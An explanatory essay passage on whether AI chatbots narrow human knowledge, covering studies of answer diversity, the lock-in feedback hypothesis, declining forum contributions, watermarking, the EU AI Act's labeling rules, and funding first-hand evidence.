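Wright and colleagues asked 27 language models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. Another model broke the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million separate claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the diversity of the claims using a measure that ecologists use for species. If four claims about a topic are equally common, the diversity is 4. If one makes up 70 per cent and the other three 10 per cent each, it falls to about 2.6.

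The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that every model's answers were less varied than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. GPT-5's answers were the most varied of the models', but still at least 18.7 per cent less varied than the search results. Letting a model search the web made its answers more varied, though the improvement was greater for topics about the United States than for some other countries. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. On topics tied to a particular country, the models' knowledge reflected English-language Wikipedia more than the local edition.

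But diversity had risen substantially over three years of new models, rather than collapsing. Variety was still low, and NDTV's *Narrower Range, Uniform Responses* reports the researchers' warning that each generation could become narrower if it trains on the less varied text of the one before. So far, measurements show no sign of this predicted decline in most of the model families.

The comparison with Google measures the variety of claims a population could encounter, not what one reader sees, since few people read 40 search results and nobody reads 200 chatbot answers to the same question. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because a false claim on one of the 40 pages counts towards Google's score. Variety across the population is still the right thing to measure for a loop, because if everyone receives the same claims, nobody knows the one that would have exposed a mistake.

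### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) claim to have the first real-world evidence that the loop between people and chatbots narrows what people think. They suggest that the loop will eventually settle a population on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. The mechanism is double counting, in which a person tells a chatbot what she thinks, the model learns from her and many others, and she later hears the view repeated and takes it as independent confirmation.

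In their formal model, an AI system gives each person's belief a weight a, and each person gives the AI's view a weight b. With n people, the group locks in to a false belief if

n × a × b > 1

For 100 people, the product reaches 1 when both weights are 0.1, so people can discount the AI's view by 90 per cent and still be at the threshold above which confidence in old beliefs grows. If both weights are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and that confidence grows by 21 per cent with each trip from people to AI and back.

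Everyone in this model also makes a fresh measurement of the truth in every round, but the group still ends up wrong. The new measurements add the same amount of evidence each round, while the double-counted confidence grows by a constant percentage and eventually outweighs them. An unbiased external signal can therefore fail to correct the group, even if it is always present, when people don't know how much of what they hear is their own opinion coming back.

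Qiu and colleagues note that people give each individual less weight as the group grows, so the threshold may be harder to reach for large n than it looks. The result also depends on nobody learning that the AI draws on its users. Someone who knew could discount the AI's view, much as an assistant could count one vote per origin instead of one per page.

Their simulation used 100 artificial people, each played by the small model GPT-4.1-Nano, with opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model summarised everyone's views, and the artificial people consulted it and updated their own. On all four questions, opinion started divided and ended near one extreme. The artificial people were told how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence about the questions. The simulation illustrates the hypothesis but provides little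 evidence of how people would behave.

The real data come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a free website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned, selected those about morality, politics or religion, and tracked how varied they were. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Variety also turned downwards around each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. A further analysis tracked the most active users individually. All six measures suggested that variety fell after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

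The researchers call this early evidence and accept that something else may have changed at the same time. The drops could also occur without a loop. A new version may refuse certain questions or handle them differently, and users would then stop raising those topics even if the model had learned nothing from them. Showing a loop would require evidence that the model had absorbed its users' earlier views, which the website's records can't provide. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments, such as a browser extension that changes chatbot answers for only some users. AI companies could run larger ones.

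### What has happened to human sources

The best evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release.

Stack Overflow had other problems, including strict moderation that put off newcomers, so a count of its questions alone couldn't show how much of the decline was due to AI. The 25 per cent figure comes from comparing the site with similar Russian and Chinese websites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little help. A general decline in online forums would have affected those sites too, so the figure is a reasonable estimate of AI's effect in the early months, though it can't be extended to the years since.

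The researchers found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users and no significant change in the quality of posts. This suggests that the questions that moved to ChatGPT were not only repetitive ones from beginners, whose loss would matter less. Research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite found a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

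Burtch and colleagues (2024), whom Bos and Bosi cite for the decline in participation, found no comparable fall in programmers' forums on Reddit. People also visit Reddit for company, so its forums seem harder to replace than a website that offers only answers.

The evidence on publishers is weaker. The 33 per cent fall in Google traffic that Kumari reported is a before-and-after comparison. AI summaries probably caused part of the fall, since readers rarely click their links, but changes in Google's ranking and in how people find news could also have contributed. Traffic is also only an indirect measure of checking. A publisher could lose a third of its readers and keep all its reporters for a while, or cut reporters before losing readers because rewriting is cheaper than reporting.

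Some paid checkers have handed their work to AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and an AI-text detector that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers used a language model. The sample was only a few dozen people, and summarising is unusually easy to hand to AI, so the figure may not apply to people who compare two answers or label images. A developer who buys such work as a human signal may still be paying for another model's judgement, with no record of it.

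These losses add to shortages that have other causes, such as the shortages of raters on X and of fluent editors in small Wikipedias. The losses don't show that people overall check less than they used to. Nobody has counted how many claims people verify in a year, and some of the effort that left public forums may have gone into private checking that isn't recorded.

### AI also makes checking cheaper

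The same technology that discourages people from checking can reduce the work involved. In Bos and Bosi's account of how people decide to check, solving the equations for the average person gives

effort = (value of accuracy − nuisance from AI errors) / (cost of checking − encouragement from others)

With invented values, effort is (1 − 0.2) / (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. If worse AI content doubles the nuisance from 0.2 to 0.4, effort drops to 0.6. But if AI tools also cut the cost of checking from 1.5 to 1.2, effort rises to about 0.86, above the original 0.8. The paper doesn't consider this case, and its pessimistic conclusion about verification depends partly on that omission.

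There is good evidence that some checking now takes much less work. AI systems can rerun the code behind most published papers they are given, Wikipedia's filters flag suspicious citations, and AI-written notes on X do about as well as human ones when both get equal exposure. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's help in designing proteins, and a study in which it gave customer-service staff useful background on the problems they were handling. In both examples, something outside the model soon shows whether the advice was good. A laboratory can make the protein, and staff can see whether the customer's problem is solved.

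An AI tool really saves checkers work when it fetches the original test, reruns a calculation or shows a person where to look, but not when it only rereads the pages the first answer came from.

### Crops, patients and machines

The strongest argument against a general collapse is that false beliefs have consequences. A bridge designed for the wrong load falls down even if many articles recommend the design. Such failures provide evidence that is independent of every model and needs no funding, but someone still has to notice them and work out the cause.

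How soon that can happen varies enormously. The delays below are rough.

| A false belief about | What goes wrong | Delay | What can hide the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gadget's battery | The screen goes dark | Hours | Different settings |
| A software update | A program crashes | Minutes to months | The fault needs rare inputs |
| A seed variety | A poor harvest | One season | Weather, pests and soil |
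| A common medicine | Patients recover less often | Days to years | Many recover anyway |
| Low doses of a chemical | More cases of cancer | Decades | Many other causes |
| The best way to run a pension system | Retired people run short | Decades | Wages, births and markets change too |
| Who started an ancient war | Nothing physical | None | |

People can quickly correct claims near the top of the table if those affected can report what happened. In the middle, a failure is visible but easy to misread. Suppose a drug raises the rate of a serious complication from 5 to 6 per cent. A doctor who treats 200 patients would expect 12 cases instead of 10 and couldn't distinguish the increase from chance. Detecting it reliably would take a trial with about 8,000 patients in each group. Doctors bled patients for centuries because recoveries seemed to confirm the treatment and deaths could be attributed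 to the illness.

Power can also keep evidence from correcting errors. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, dominated Soviet biology for roughly three decades. Harvests provided evidence about his methods every year, but scientists who pointed to it risked their jobs and sometimes their lives.

For claims near the bottom, the loop can complete many cycles before a physical failure exposes an error. If AI developers retrain once a year and an error grows by the invented factor of 1.2 per cycle, it will grow 38-fold over a 20-year delay. Much of what people ask chatbots about involves claims like these, including how to bring up children, what to eat over a lifetime and which policies make a country richer. These subjects were hard to get right long before AI. Errors stayed in check mainly because separate groups of people disagreed and collected their own data, so a loss of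 variety would do the most harm in the subjects where physical failure helps least.

History, law and ethics have no physical test, but some of them have other outside evidence. A historian can check a document in an archive, and a lawyer can read the court's judgment. This works as long as the originals survive and people still consult them.

### Marking AI content

A label on AI text could at least stop a curator from mistaking copies for independent sources. One of the two main labeling techniques is C2PA, an open standard from a group of technology and media companies. It attaches a signed record of who made the file, which tools they used and what they changed afterwards. The signature reveals tampering, but the record usually disappears when someone takes a screenshot or copies the text into another document.

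A watermark is part of the content itself. In a common method for text, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half at each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Human writing uses favoured words about 50 per cent of the time. If a model uses them 65 per cent of the time, a 200-word passage contains about 130. Fewer than one in 50,000 human passages would contain that many by chance. Rewriting half of the words lowers the count to about 115, which about one in 50 human passages would reach. The watermark therefore identifies unedited text but becomes unreliable after ordinary editing. Anyone who runs an open model can also leave the watermark out.

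Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that it can be detected as artificial, as far as is technically feasible. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated. Under the Act's original timetable, both duties started on 2 August 2026.

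Both duties have exceptions that matter for the loop. The marking duty doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged. The disclosure duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This second exception is fair to a newspaper that really checks its drafts, but an editor who approves 50 articles in an hour can claim it too.

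Even perfect labels would show only where text came from, not whether it is true. Bos and Bosi cite the AI Act in support of filtering AI errors before they spread, but no filtering happens until a search company or developer decides how to use the labels.

Signed records may be more useful for human evidence than for AI text. A tester could sign the battery log and the video of the screen shutting off, and an AI assistant could then favor the page that includes them. A dishonest tester could still stage a test, but signing a fake under a real name is riskier than publishing another anonymous buying guide.

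### Keeping old text and paying for new facts

Text from before 2023 contains very little AI writing, and Common Crawl and the Internet Archive hold large collections of it. In Bos and Bosi's model, the old data that an AI system keeps still contains its old errors, whereas a clean archive would add none. Suppose half of the AI's error carries over, 40 per cent of its data comes from current society and 10 per cent comes from an error-free archive. When the system is near its threshold, the AI's error then settles at about 80 per cent of society's. This has the same effect as a filter with f = 0.2, and in the earlier example with 15 per cent verification, it would turn slow growth in errors into slow decline.

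Every real archive contains errors, and none can include anything that happened after it was made. In Acemoglu and colleagues' equation, a stock of 4 falls to 2 after five periods with no new learning. Old text is more valuable as a reference for detecting lost details and gradual bias in later text.

Random audits could supply the measurements that all these models lack. People complain about AI answers they already doubt, so complaints can't show how many errors go unnoticed. An auditor who picked 400 recent answers at random and checked each against first-hand evidence could estimate an error rate of 9 per cent to within about 3 percentage points. Repeating this every few months would show whether errors are growing. Auditing a random sample of paid raters at work would show how many ask a chatbot. But 400 answers are far too few to catch a rare false claim, so an audit would measure the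 problem without removing much of it.

None of this creates new facts, and the economic models suggest people will produce too few of them. This part of the theory is better supported than its predictions of collapse, since people have long been known to invest too little in knowledge that others can copy. A cap on AI accuracy would make advice worse so that people went back to learning for themselves, which would harm users immediately for an uncertain gain. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling of human knowledge always raises welfare in their model, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, which rejects much of that model, also recommends pooling more knowledge that people have validated.

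Paying for first-hand work directly would be simpler. Say a proper battery test costs $500 and a website earns 5 cents per reader. The website breaks even at 10,000 readers, and if a third of them switch to AI answers, it loses about $167 per test. If an assistant gave the result to 100,000 people, a payment of half a cent per answer would cover the whole cost. The assistant's owner would have to trace the result to its origin to know whom to pay, and that tracing would also stop the assistant from counting three copies of one test as three tests.

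Payment would also attract fakes, because making up a test is cheaper than running one. A fund that paid per article would soon be buying AI text. It would have to pay instead for evidence that outsiders can inspect, such as raw readings and the name of the person who took them, and occasionally send someone to repeat the test.
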